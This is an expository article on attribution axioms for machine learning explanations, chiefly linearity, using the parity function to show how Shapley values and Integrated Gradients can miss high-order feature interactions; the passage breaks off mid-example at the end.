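# The Linearity Axiom in Feature Attribution and Its Limits on Parity and Other Highly Nonlinear Functions

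## What attribution scores are and why linearity is required of them

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine learning model. The model takes a list of input features (the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence, the entries of a loan application) and returns a number. An attribution method gives each feature a score for its share in that number. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) scores the pixels of retinal photographs for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, which a specialist might want to know before trusting the grade.

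Attribution scores are hard to test by experiment, because a strange score may come from a strange model just as well as from a bad method. Designers of attribution methods have therefore relied on axioms, which are properties that any reasonable set of scores should have. The linearity axiom requires each feature's score for the sum of two models to equal the sum of its scores for the individual models. The hard cases for this axiom are functions whose output depends on many features jointly. The purest example is the parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. The axioms are consistent with one another on parity, and methods that satisfy them still return scores, but it is doubtful whether we can infer the model's behavior from those scores.

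### Baselines and masked games

A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to something, usually a baseline. A baseline is an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image for a vision network or a vector of zeros for a text network. An attribution of the output F(x) relative to a baseline x′ is a list of numbers, one for each feature.

A single baseline can be arbitrary, so some methods replace it with a distribution of reference inputs, called a background distribution. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) recommends choosing the distribution to fit the question. For example, to explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, one would compare it with the essays that received an A−, not with all the essays.

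Either choice defines a masked game, which assigns a value v(S) to each set S of features. With a single baseline, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values and the rest take their baseline values. With a background distribution, v(S) is the average of that output over baselines drawn from the distribution. The term "game" comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is the worth that a coalition S of players can produce. For a model with n features, the game has 2ⁿ values, which an attribution method must condense into n scores.

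Merrick and Taly give an example in which a removals firm uses a model that returns 1 if an applicant is both male and a good lifter, and 0 otherwise. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. They explain the model's output for a man who lifts well. The table shows his masked game under three choices of reference, with the resulting Shapley values.

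| Source of the absent features | v(neither) | v(male) | v(lifter) | v(both) | Score of "male" | Score of "lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The applicant pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All four combinations equally | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The Shapley value of a feature is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which one can switch the features from baseline to input. In the row for the applicant pool, switching on "male" first leaves the output at 0.5, and switching it on after "lifter" raises the output from 0.9 to 1. The average of 0 and 0.1 is 0.05. In general, with N for the set of all n features,

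φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and his co-authors, applies to models with a gradient and moves all features together. It accumulates the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies it by each feature's change:

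IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt.

Integrated Gradients integrates because the gradient at the input alone can be zero even when a feature has changed the output. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates this with the one-feature function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At the input x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1.

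### The axioms

Five requirements recur in this literature. Game theorists call completeness "efficiency", and the Integrated Gradients paper calls dummy "Sensitivity(b)".

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). | If the output is 0.7 at the input and 0.2 at the baseline, the scores sum to 0.5. |
| Dummy | A feature that never changes the output scores zero. | In a hiring model that reads only an applicant's sex, lifting ability scores zero. |
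| Symmetry | Features that play the same role score the same. | In a model of x₁ + x₂, with both features at 1 and both baselines at 0, the two scores are equal. |
| Linearity | The scores of aF + bG are a times those of F plus b times those of G. | A feature that scores 3 in one model and 1 in another scores 2 in their average. |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output on every input get the same scores. | A network that computes max(x₁, x₂) directly and one that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ get the same scores. |

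For Shapley values, the first four are statements about the masked game, and they hold for the model only if the game is suitable for that model. The removals firm's model treats its two features alike, yet against the applicant pool sex scores 0.05 and lifting ability scores 0.45, because good lifters are rarer there than men. Merrick and Taly also examine a version of the game that draws the absent features from applicants who share the features kept. In that version, lifting ability gets the same score as sex, 0.05, even when the model uses only sex, merely because the two are correlated in the pool.

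### Where linearity comes from

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a solution for cooperative games. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) extends it to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually, and bases the extension on symmetry, linearity and positivity. Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book gave economists a rule for sharing the cost of a joint project among those whose demands caused it, and Integrated Gradients applies that rule to a neural network.

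Cost-sharing ideas were applied to attribution before the work on neural networks. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) considered a firm whose spending is the product of the amount it buys, the foreign price and the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the rate. These add up to 130.5, but spending rose by 86, so the method violates completeness, which requires attributions to sum to the actual change.

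They gave two reasons for requiring additivity, which is linearity with a = b = 1. First, if a system consists of independent processes whose results add up, an analyst should be able to attribute each process separately and add the scores. Second, attribution amounts to replacing a function with a linear account of it, so a method should keep whatever linear structure the function already has. Six years later, Sundararajan and colleagues similarly wanted the attributions "to preserve any linearity within the network".

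Linearity also does most of the work in the proof that the Shapley value is unique, which Gevaert and Saeys (2024) in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* set out in a short form. For a set R of features, take the simplest joint game: its value is 1 when every feature in R is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside R are dummies and score zero. Features inside R are symmetric, so they score the same, and by completeness their scores sum to 1. Each therefore scores 1/|R|. Now every masked game, after subtraction of its value for the empty set, is a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way. This is its Möbius expansion. If a_R is the weight of the term for R, linearity leaves only one possibility:

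φᵢ = the sum of a_R / |R| over all sets R that contain i.

For the applicant pool in the first table, the expansion has a weight of 0 for "male" alone, 0.4 for "lifter" alone and 0.1 for the pair. The formula gives half of the 0.1 to each feature, which reproduces the scores of 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "lifter". The Shapley value thus divides every joint term equally among the features in it, but readers cannot tell from the scores alone how much came from joint terms. They cannot see, for example, that 0.05 of a lifter's 0.45 depends on his being a man.

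More generally, Gevaert and Saeys recall that any linear value is a weighted sum of the numbers v(S), with the same weights for every game. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) state the counterpart for continuous models, which is that a linear method whose scores vary continuously with the model is an integral of the model's output against a fixed measure. The measure may depend on the input and the feature but not on the model, so the method must weigh outputs the same way for a nearly additive network and for parity.

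Linearity is convenient in practice. Merrick and Taly use it to prove that the Shapley values for a background distribution are the average of the Shapley values for its individual reference inputs, which lets them attach confidence intervals to the scores. But the average can mislead. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a mean score close to zero for one prediction because positive and negative scores cancelled, yet it had the largest absolute score against more than 60% of the individual references.

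### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Sundararajan and his co-authors claimed that Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms. They made two other claims, both of which turned out to be faulty as stated. The first was that only path methods, which accumulate the gradient along some path (not necessarily a straight one) from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. The second was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

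The problem with the second is easiest to see on the product x₁·x₂, which Lerma and Lucas (2021) work through in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. For any path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the path, the score of x₂ is the area above it, and the two sum to 1. Symmetry requires the areas to be equal here, and more generally it requires the two features to stay equal along the path. But the axiom applies only when the features have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input. Lerma and Lucas built a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in the others. This method preserves symmetry but is not Integrated Gradients. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to use it.

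The first half was flawed because it relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 for cost sharing, where higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that a network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative scores must be allowed. Paths on which a feature reverses direction then also satisfy all four axioms, although Friedman's theorem covers only paths on which no feature does. Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, fixes this. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from baseline towards input.

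*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) brings together the corrected theory. The methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never reverse direction. The Shapley value with a single baseline is one such method, since it averages over the n! paths that switch the n features one at a time. Identifying Integrated Gradients uniquely requires further conditions, and the paper gives four characterizations that do so.

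- Among methods that use one non-reversing path, it is the only one that satisfies symmetry and also gives the same scores after a change of units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
- Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and the same indifference to units suffice if one adds proportionality. When the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each score must be proportional to its input.
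- Completeness, dummy and linearity suffice for smooth models together with symmetric monotonicity, under which a feature with a steeper effect throughout never gets a lower score per unit of change. Networks with ReLU units need a slightly stronger version.
- The last route starts from products of powers. At x₁ = x₂ = 2, with a zero baseline, the function x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ equals 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives each feature half; Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, in proportion to the exponents. A continuity condition extends this rule to other smooth functions.

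In their overview of these results, linearity is the only axiom they mark as an assumption of every result. They think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and they do not conclude that Integrated Gradients is the right method everywhere. An example from 2017 supports their view. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half.

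*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists the axioms as the standard for path methods, but limits the uniqueness result to the classes of methods for which it holds. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) introduces a path method for features that depend on one another and checks it against each axiom. The method fails one axiom but satisfies linearity, because its extra factors depend only on the causal graph and its mechanisms, not on the model being explained. Taimeskhanov and Garreau are more critical of the axioms. They find completeness and dummy too restrictive and retain only linearity.

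### Linear methods and linear models

The linearity axiom applies to the attribution method and does not require the model to be linear. It requires that when two models are combined, their scores combine in the same way. A linear model is one whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of its features, and few models of interest are linear.

With a baseline of 0, the one-feature model F(x) = x² gives its feature a score of 9 at x = 3. Doubling the model to 2x² doubles the score to 18, as the linearity axiom requires. Doubling the input to 6 instead quadruples the score to 36 because the model is not linear in x, and this violates no axiom. The axiom determines the scores for an average of two networks from their individual scores, but it does not do so for their product or for a sigmoid applied to their sum.

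The scores are most informative for additive models, which are sums of functions of one feature each. Linear models are a special case. Consider

F(x) = 2x₁ + x₂² − 3x₃,

with all baselines at 0 and the input (4, 3, 1). The output rises from 0 to 14. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness and dummy already determine the scores of a function of a single feature: that feature receives the whole change in output and every other feature receives zero. With linearity the same holds term by term, so any method that satisfies the three axioms must return 8, 9 and −3.

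These three scores determine the whole masked game, because all eight values of v(S) are sums of scores. Resetting x₂ to its baseline lowers the output by 9, whether or not the other two features are reset. Resetting x₁ and x₂ together lowers it by 17. But the scores cover only the baseline and input values of each feature. We can't work out from the 9 what happens at x₂ = 1, or that the slope at x₂ = 3 is 6 and not 3.

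Adding a weak joint term, 0.1·x₁·x₂, brings the output to 15.2, and both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients return 8.6, 9.6 and −3. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree exactly when the function is the sum of an additive function and a multilinear one, in which no feature has a power above 1 within any term. Resetting x₂ lowers the output by 10.2 if x₁ is at its input value and by 9 if x₁ is at its baseline. The score of 9.6 is off by 0.6 in either case, which most users could accept, and the error grows in proportion to the coefficient of the joint term.

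Attribution scores describe a smooth network well in the same sense, to the extent that it is nearly additive between baseline and input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau make part of this precise. For any method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity, and any reference point x₀, the scores equal the gradient at x₀ times each feature's change, plus the scores of a remainder. If the features lie between 0 and 1, the remainder's scores have size at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, measured by the norm of its matrix of second derivatives, and L limits how fast the scores can change with the model's outputs. If M is small, all such methods give nearly the same scores, close to those of a linear approximation of the model.

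The condition on L holds for Shapley values with a fixed baseline because they are finite weighted sums of outputs. It does not always hold for Integrated Gradients. For example, the function 0.01·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its scores at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) are 10 and −10. A bound in terms of M still follows directly from the formula for Integrated Gradients, since the curvature limits how fast the gradient can change along the path.

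A function can be curved and still additive. The term x₂², for example, is curved but harmless because it involves only one feature. The scores become hard to interpret when the function has mixed curvature, meaning a nonzero ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ for two different features. This derivative measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. A smooth function of features that range over fixed intervals is additive exactly when all of these mixed derivatives are zero.

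A trained network's score can be far from linear as its input is scaled up. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled thirty images from black to full brightness and recorded an image classifier's score for each image's top label. For most images, the score had flattened out by one fifth of full brightness.

### Parity, and what scores leave out

No additive function approximates parity well. Parity returns 1 if the number of ones among its inputs is odd and 0 if it is even; with two inputs it is exclusive or (XOR). Changing any single bit always changes the output, but whether the output goes up or down depends on all the other bits. XOR is not additive because switching x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ = 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ = 1, whereas in an additive function the effect of x₁ would be the same for both values of x₂.

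With inputs 0 and 1, XOR is the polynomial

x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂.

For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), this is also the Möbius expansion of the masked game. It has one term for each feature alone, with weight 1, and one term for the pair, with weight −2. The order of a term is the number of features in it, so XOR has two terms of order 1 and one of order 2. Parity on n bits has a term for every nonempty set of features, 2ⁿ − 1 in all, and the term for a set of k features has weight (−2)ᵏ⁻¹.

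A change of coding makes nearly all of this disappear. Write 1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, in the inputs and in the output. XOR becomes the single product

x₁·x₂,

since the product is −1 exactly when one of the two bits is a one. Parity on n bits is likewise the product of all n inputs. The general tool here is the Fourier expansion, the unique way of writing a function of binary inputs as a weighted sum of parities of subsets of the inputs. The weight of a subset is the average, over all possible inputs, of the function times that subset's parity. For XOR the weights of the single features are zero, because on average over the other bit, knowing one bit says nothing about the output.

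The two expansions describe the same function. Substituting 1 − 2x for each coded input turns the Fourier product into (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂), and converting the output back to 0 and 1 gives the Möbius expansion, x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂. The Möbius expansion measures changes from a single baseline, where each bit has an effect of its own, but these individual effects cancel in the Fourier expansion because it averages over all inputs.

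Attribution methods score XOR as they do any other function, but they give one score to each feature and none to the pair. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed Integrated Gradients, recognised this limitation from the start. In 2016 they gave the example of a molecule that binds to a site only if it has certain atoms and certain bonds between them, and wrote that attributions "have no way to represent these interactions". They said the limitation comes from the problem statement, so it applies to every technique that scores individual input features.

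## The parity function scored by Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

In the coding with −1 and 1, the parity of n inputs is the product

f(x) = x₁·x₂·…·xₙ,

so reversing any one input always reverses the output. The attribution scores of this function are simple enough to work out by hand, and we can check them against that behavior.

### Shapley values with the opposite input as baseline

In the first case, the baseline differs from the input in every feature, so x′ = −x. If we switch the features from baseline to input one at a time, in any order, each switch reverses the output, so the marginal contributions alternate between −2 and +2. The last switch changes the output from −f(x) to f(x), so it contributes 2f(x). The switch before it contributes −2f(x), and the signs keep alternating back to the first switch.

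So a feature's contribution depends only on its position in the order. Over all n! orders, each feature takes each position equally often, so its Shapley value is the average of the alternating sequence. If n is even, the terms cancel and every feature scores 0, but if n is odd, one term is left over and every feature scores 2f(x)/n. The table shows these scores for inputs of all 1s and baselines of all −1s.

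| n | Output after 0, 1, 2, … switches | Marginal contributions | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, −1, 1 | −2, +2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | +2, −2, +2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | −2, +2, −2, +2 | 0 |
| 5 | −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | +2, −2, +2, −2, +2 | 2/5 |

For n = 2, the Möbius expansion of XOR, x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂, also gives each feature a score of 1 + (−2)/2 = 0.

These scores violate no axiom. For even n, the output is the same at the baseline and at the input, so completeness requires the scores to sum to zero, and symmetry then makes each score zero. The dummy axiom allows this even though flipping any feature always changes the output. For odd n, the scores all have the same sign but shrink as n grows. With 101 inputs, each score is about 0.02 in size, while flipping any input changes the output by 2.

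Features with the same value in the baseline and the input never change, so they score zero. The m features that differ behave like a parity of m inputs, and each scores 2f(x)/m if m is odd and 0 if m is even. The score equals the effect of flipping the feature at the input only when m = 1.

### Random baselines

The single baseline can be replaced with a uniform background distribution, in which each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. If any feature is absent, the product is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so its average is 0. The masked game is therefore 0 for every set of features except the full set, where it is f(x). This is f(x) times the unanimity game for all n features (in the terms of *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026)), so each feature's score is f(x)/n.

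Averaging over individual baselines gives the same result. For n = 3, the first feature differs from the input in four of the eight possible baselines. In one of these, it is the only feature that differs, and it scores 2f(x). In two, one other feature also differs, and it scores 0. In the last, all three differ, and it scores 2f(x)/3. Its average score over all eight baselines is f(x)/3.

These scores are never zero, but each is the output divided by n, so they contain no information beyond the output. An additive model can have the same scores. At the input (1, 1, 1), three-input parity and the average (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 both return 1, and both give each feature a score of 1/3. Flipping one feature lowers the average to 1/3 but lowers parity to −1.

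Influence, a measure used in research on Boolean functions, does capture these flips. The influence of an input is the fraction of all input strings at which flipping it flips the output. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (Banakh and Michno, 2026) points out that every input of parity has influence 1, the largest possible value. The paper also recalls a theorem by Guillermo Owen that connects influence with Shapley values. The theorem concerns an input's influence when each bit is 1 with probability p, averaged over all p from 0 to 1. For functions that never fall when a bit rises from 0 to 1, this average equals the Shapley value with the all-zeros string as baseline and the all-ones string as input. For parity, the average is 1 for every input because a flip always reverses the output, whereas the Shapley value is 0 or 1/n. The two differ because influence ignores whether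 the output rises or falls, while the Shapley value adds the rises and falls together, and in parity they largely cancel.

### Integrated Gradients on the product formula

Integrated Gradients needs a model that accepts real numbers. The simplest choice is to apply the product formula to them as well. From the baseline −x to the input x, the straight line passes through the points (2t − 1)·x, with t running from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is the product of the other n − 1 inputs, so each of them contributes a factor 2t − 1. After multiplying by the feature's change, 2xᵢ, we get

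IGᵢ = 2f(x) · ∫₀¹ (2t − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ dt.

For even n, the integrand is negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second, and the two halves cancel, so the integral is 0. For odd n, the integral is 1/n. Each feature's score is therefore 0 when n is even and 2f(x)/n when n is odd, which is exactly its Shapley value for this baseline.

With the baseline at 0 the path passes through t·x, and

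IGᵢ = f(x) · ∫₀¹ tⁿ⁻¹ dt = f(x)/n,

which matches the uniform background distribution. Zero is not a possible value of a binary input, but it is the average of −1 and 1. Because the product formula is linear in each input separately, setting an input to 0 has the same effect as averaging over its two values.

The agreement between the two methods follows from Owen's multilinear extension of a game. The extension assigns to each point of the unit cube the game's expected value when each player joins independently with probability equal to that player's coordinate. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a player's Shapley value as the integral of the extension's partial derivative in that player's coordinate along the main diagonal of the cube. After rescaling, the product formula between baseline and input is the multilinear extension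 of its own masked game, and the straight path of Integrated Gradients is that diagonal.

Sun and Sundararajan's explicit scores for products of two and three variables, which hold for any baseline, confirm these results. When the inputs to a two-variable product change from r to s, the first variable's score is (s₁ − r₁)·(r₂ + s₂)/2, which is zero if r₂ = −s₂.

### A zigzag network for the same function

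The product is only one way to extend parity to real numbers. The output of three-input parity depends only on how many inputs are −1, and hence only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The sums −3, −1, 1 and 3 correspond to the outputs −1, 1, −1 and 1. A small network can join these four points with straight lines:

g(s) = s + 2 − 2·ReLU(s + 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 1).

Its graph is a zigzag that rises, falls and rises again. The network returns the same outputs as the product on all eight binary inputs.

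The product formula and the zigzag g both return −1 at the input (1, 1, −1) and 0 at the baseline 0. For the product formula, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of −1/3. For the zigzag, the sum of the features rises from 0 to 1 along the path, where g has a slope of −1. Each feature's score is its change from the baseline times this slope, so the scores are (−1, −1, +1). Both sets of scores sum to −1, as completeness requires.

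The zigzag's scores suggest that the first two inputs lowered the output and the third raised it, while the product's scores suggest that all three lowered it equally. The two networks give the same outputs on binary inputs. In both, flipping any one of the three inputs raises the output from −1 to 1.

The unusual baseline is not the only cause of the disagreement. The table repeats the comparison with the binary baseline (−1, −1, 1) and adds the Shapley values.

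| Method and reference | Product | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −1, −1, +1 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −2/3, −2/3, +1/3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (−1, −1, 1) | −2/3, −2/3, −2/3 | −2, −2, +2 |
| Shapley value, baseline (−1, −1, 1) | −2/3, −2/3, −2/3 | −2/3, −2/3, −2/3 |
| Shapley value, uniform background | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 |

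The last two rows agree because their Shapley values use the model's output only at binary inputs. Integrated Gradients always uses the model's output at inputs between the binary ones, even if both ends of the path are binary. The Shapley value also does this if the baseline is 0.

This disagreement is consistent with implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues require only for networks that agree on all inputs. These two networks differ on non-binary inputs. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), for example, the product returns 0.125 and the zigzag returns −0.5. But if the data contain only −1 and 1, they cannot distinguish the two networks, and training that fits parity perfectly could produce either. A user who cares only about binary inputs would then receive different explanations of the same behavior, depending on which network training produced.

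### Where linearity enters

So far the model was a single parity, for which dummy, symmetry and completeness were enough to determine the Shapley values. Linearity matters when a masked game mixes several parities, as every masked game does in general. The game has its own Fourier expansion, in which the binary variables record which features are present. For a set T of features, let χ_T(S) be 1 if S contains an even number of the features in T, and −1 if it contains an odd number. With weights β_T, the expansion is

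v(S) = the sum of β_T · χ_T(S) over all sets T.

*SPEX* (2025) applies essentially the same expansion to language models, with a mask in place of each absent word.

For a single parity χ_T, features outside T are dummies and score zero, and the features in T all score the same by symmetry. By completeness, the scores sum to χ_T at the full set minus χ_T at the empty set. χ_T is 1 at the empty set, which contains no features in T. At the full set, which contains all of them, χ_T is 1 if the order |T| is even and −1 if it is odd. The scores therefore sum to 0 when the order is even and to −2 when it is odd.

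By linearity we can multiply these scores by the weights and add them up:

φᵢ = −2 · the sum of β_T / |T| over all sets T of odd order that contain i.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) lists this formula among its conversions from Fourier weights to attribution scores. Terms of even order contribute nothing to the scores, however large their weights are. Terms of higher odd order do contribute, but linearity adds their contributions to those of the single-feature terms, and the two can't be distinguished in the total. For example, a third-order parity with weight 3 adds as much to the score of each of its three features as a single-feature term with weight 1 would.

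It may seem odd that even orders vanish here, since the formula based on the Möbius expansion counts terms of every order. The two expansions use different building blocks. The simplest joint game for two features, which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, equals

¼ · (1 − χ₁ − χ₂ + χ₁₂).

The AND of two binary features is a single second-order term in the Möbius expansion, but its Fourier expansion also contains first-order terms. These terms each have a weight of −¼ and give each feature a score of ½, an equal share of the output of 1.

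### The odd part of a game

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove the general statement behind this cancellation without using the Fourier expansion. Write Sᶜ for the set of features outside S. A game is even if v(S) = v(Sᶜ) for every S, and odd if v(S) = −v(Sᶜ). Every game is the sum of an even part and an odd part:

v_even(S) = (v(S) + v(Sᶜ))/2 and v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(Sᶜ))/2.

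They prove that the Shapley values of a game equal those of its odd part. The proof begins by collecting all the places where a given v(S) occurs in the Shapley formula for feature i. If S contains i, then v(S) has the positive weight (|S| − 1)!(n − |S|)!/n!. The complement Sᶜ does not contain i, and v(Sᶜ) has the same weight with a minus sign. The formula therefore becomes

φᵢ = the sum of [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] · ( v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ) over all sets S that contain i.

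In an even game, every difference v(S) − v(Sᶜ) is zero, so all scores are zero. By linearity, the even part of any other game also contributes nothing to its scores.

With a single baseline, v(S) is the output when the features in S keep their input values and the rest are reset to the baseline, and v(Sᶜ) is the output when the two sets are swapped. With the opposite baseline, two-input parity gives v(S) = v(Sᶜ) for every S, so the game is entirely even. Three-input parity gives v(S) = −v(Sᶜ), so the game is entirely odd.

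### Paired sampling and OddSHAP

The result also explains why paired sampling, a common shortcut, works. A masked game has too many values to compute when n is large, so practical methods evaluate a sample of them. KernelSHAP, a standard estimator, fits an additive function to the sampled values by weighted least squares and uses its coefficients as the scores. PermutationSHAP averages marginal contributions over a sample of orders. Paired sampling adds the complement of every sampled set, or the reverse of every sampled order.

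Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that, for large samples, pairing never increases the variance of KernelSHAP. They also proved that paired KernelSHAP and paired PermutationSHAP are exact if the Möbius expansion has no terms above order two. In that case, KernelSHAP needs only enough distinct sets to determine the fit, and PermutationSHAP needs only one ordering of the features and its reverse.

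Averaging a feature order with its reverse gives the correct Shapley values for parity on two inputs but not on three. For two inputs, one order gives contributions of −2 and +2 and the reverse gives +2 and −2, so each feature's average is the correct score, 0. For three inputs, the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives +2, −2 and +2, and the reverse order gives each feature the same contribution again. The estimate is therefore (2, −2, 2), but each true score is 2/3.

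In *PolySHAP* (2026), Fumagalli, Witter and Musco fitted functions with joint terms instead of purely additive functions. They found that paired KernelSHAP returns the same scores as a paired fit that includes all second-order terms. In experiments, raising the fit from any odd order to the next even order also left the scores unchanged, and they conjectured that this always holds.

Fumagalli and colleagues proved the conjecture. Let a be the error of the fitted function on the even part of the game at S, and b its error on the odd part. The total error is a + b at S and a − b at Sᶜ. The sum of the two squares is

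(a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2a² + 2b²,

with no term in which a and b are multiplied. Least squares on paired samples therefore fits the two parts separately, and errors on the even part cannot disturb the odd part. Going from an odd order to the next even one adds only even functions to the fit, so it cannot change the scores.

The OddSHAP estimator uses this. It samples sets in pairs and fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled outputs. It extracts the odd-order Fourier terms with the largest weights from the trees. It then fits these terms and all the single-feature terms to the original samples, and converts the fitted weights into Shapley values with the formula above.

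The experiments covered eight masked games with 14 to 101 features. With about 100 model evaluations per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank among eleven estimators at 1.50, followed by RegressionMSR at 2.62. On a crime data set with 101 features, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for the runner-up. With 10,000 evaluations and roughly 1,000 terms in the fit, its error was at most one-sixth that of a fit without joint terms.

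RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on the two neural networks in the comparison, a sentiment classifier and an image classifier. A competing design that assumes all terms of order five and above are zero did better than OddSHAP on most of the tree-based models, but its error on the sentiment classifier was about 35 times OddSHAP's. To find out why, Fumagalli and colleagues estimated the Fourier weights. They found almost no weight beyond the fifth order in the tree-based models, but a significant amount in both neural networks. High-order parities therefore also occur outside artificial examples, at least in the masked games of these two networks.

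OddSHAP's running time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations unless the user limits the number of terms. Pairing halves the number of independently sampled sets, so it could in principle do worse than unpaired sampling, although it did better in all of the OddSHAP paper's tests.

OddSHAP improves the accuracy of Shapley value estimates. It can ignore the even part of the function because that part has no effect on Shapley values, but the even part may contain everything that needs explaining. For two-input parity with the opposite baseline, a perfect estimator returns zero for both inputs.

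### How much the scores leave out

Shapley values are n scores that depend linearly on the 2ⁿ values of a masked game, so the games whose scores are all zero form a space of 2ⁿ − n dimensions. Adding any of these games to a masked game leaves its scores unchanged. For n = 10, this space has 1,024 − 10 = 1,014 dimensions.

The Fourier expansion separates the lost information into two parts. Of the 1,024 parities on ten features, 512 have even order and score zero individually. One of these is the constant term, which only shifts all outputs and could be recovered from the output at the baseline. The other 512 parities have odd order, but adding their attributions together, as linearity requires, reduces their 512 weights to ten numbers and loses another 502 dimensions.

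Averaging the marginal contributions by a different rule does not solve the problem. Semivalues are averaging rules in which the weight of a marginal contribution depends only on how many features are already present. They include the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, which weights all sets equally. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) builds on Kleinberg and Weiss (1985) to study what can be learned about a game from all its semivalues together. With the value of the empty set fixed at zero, games on n players have 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions, and the semivalues together capture n² − n + 1 of them. With ten features as the players, that is 91 of 1,023.

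With up to three players, every nonzero game gives at least one player a nonzero score under some semivalue. This is no longer true with four players a, b, c and d. For example, a game can have Möbius weights of +1 for the pairs ab and cd, −1 for the pairs ac and bd, and zero for every other coalition. Each player belongs to one positive and one negative pair, so the weights of that player's pairs sum to zero, and every semivalue gives all four players a score of zero.

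Not every semivalue misses parity. One semivalue scores each feature by its contribution when all the others are already present. With the opposite baseline, it gives every feature of parity a score of 2f(x), the full effect of a flip. But these scores sum to 2n·f(x), while the output changes by 0 or 2f(x), so this semivalue violates completeness.

The loss is more serious for some games than for others. Fried measures how visible various games are to the family and obtains 0.90 to 1.00 for classical applications, such as dividing airport landing fees, but 0.089 for a random game. He concludes that the Shapley value owes its good reputation to unrepresentative cases, and that no one could have detected this from the values themselves, because the missing part has no effect on them.

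### Hiding a large parity in an additive model

A four-feature example shows how large the hidden part can be. Let each input be −1 or 1, and compare the additive model

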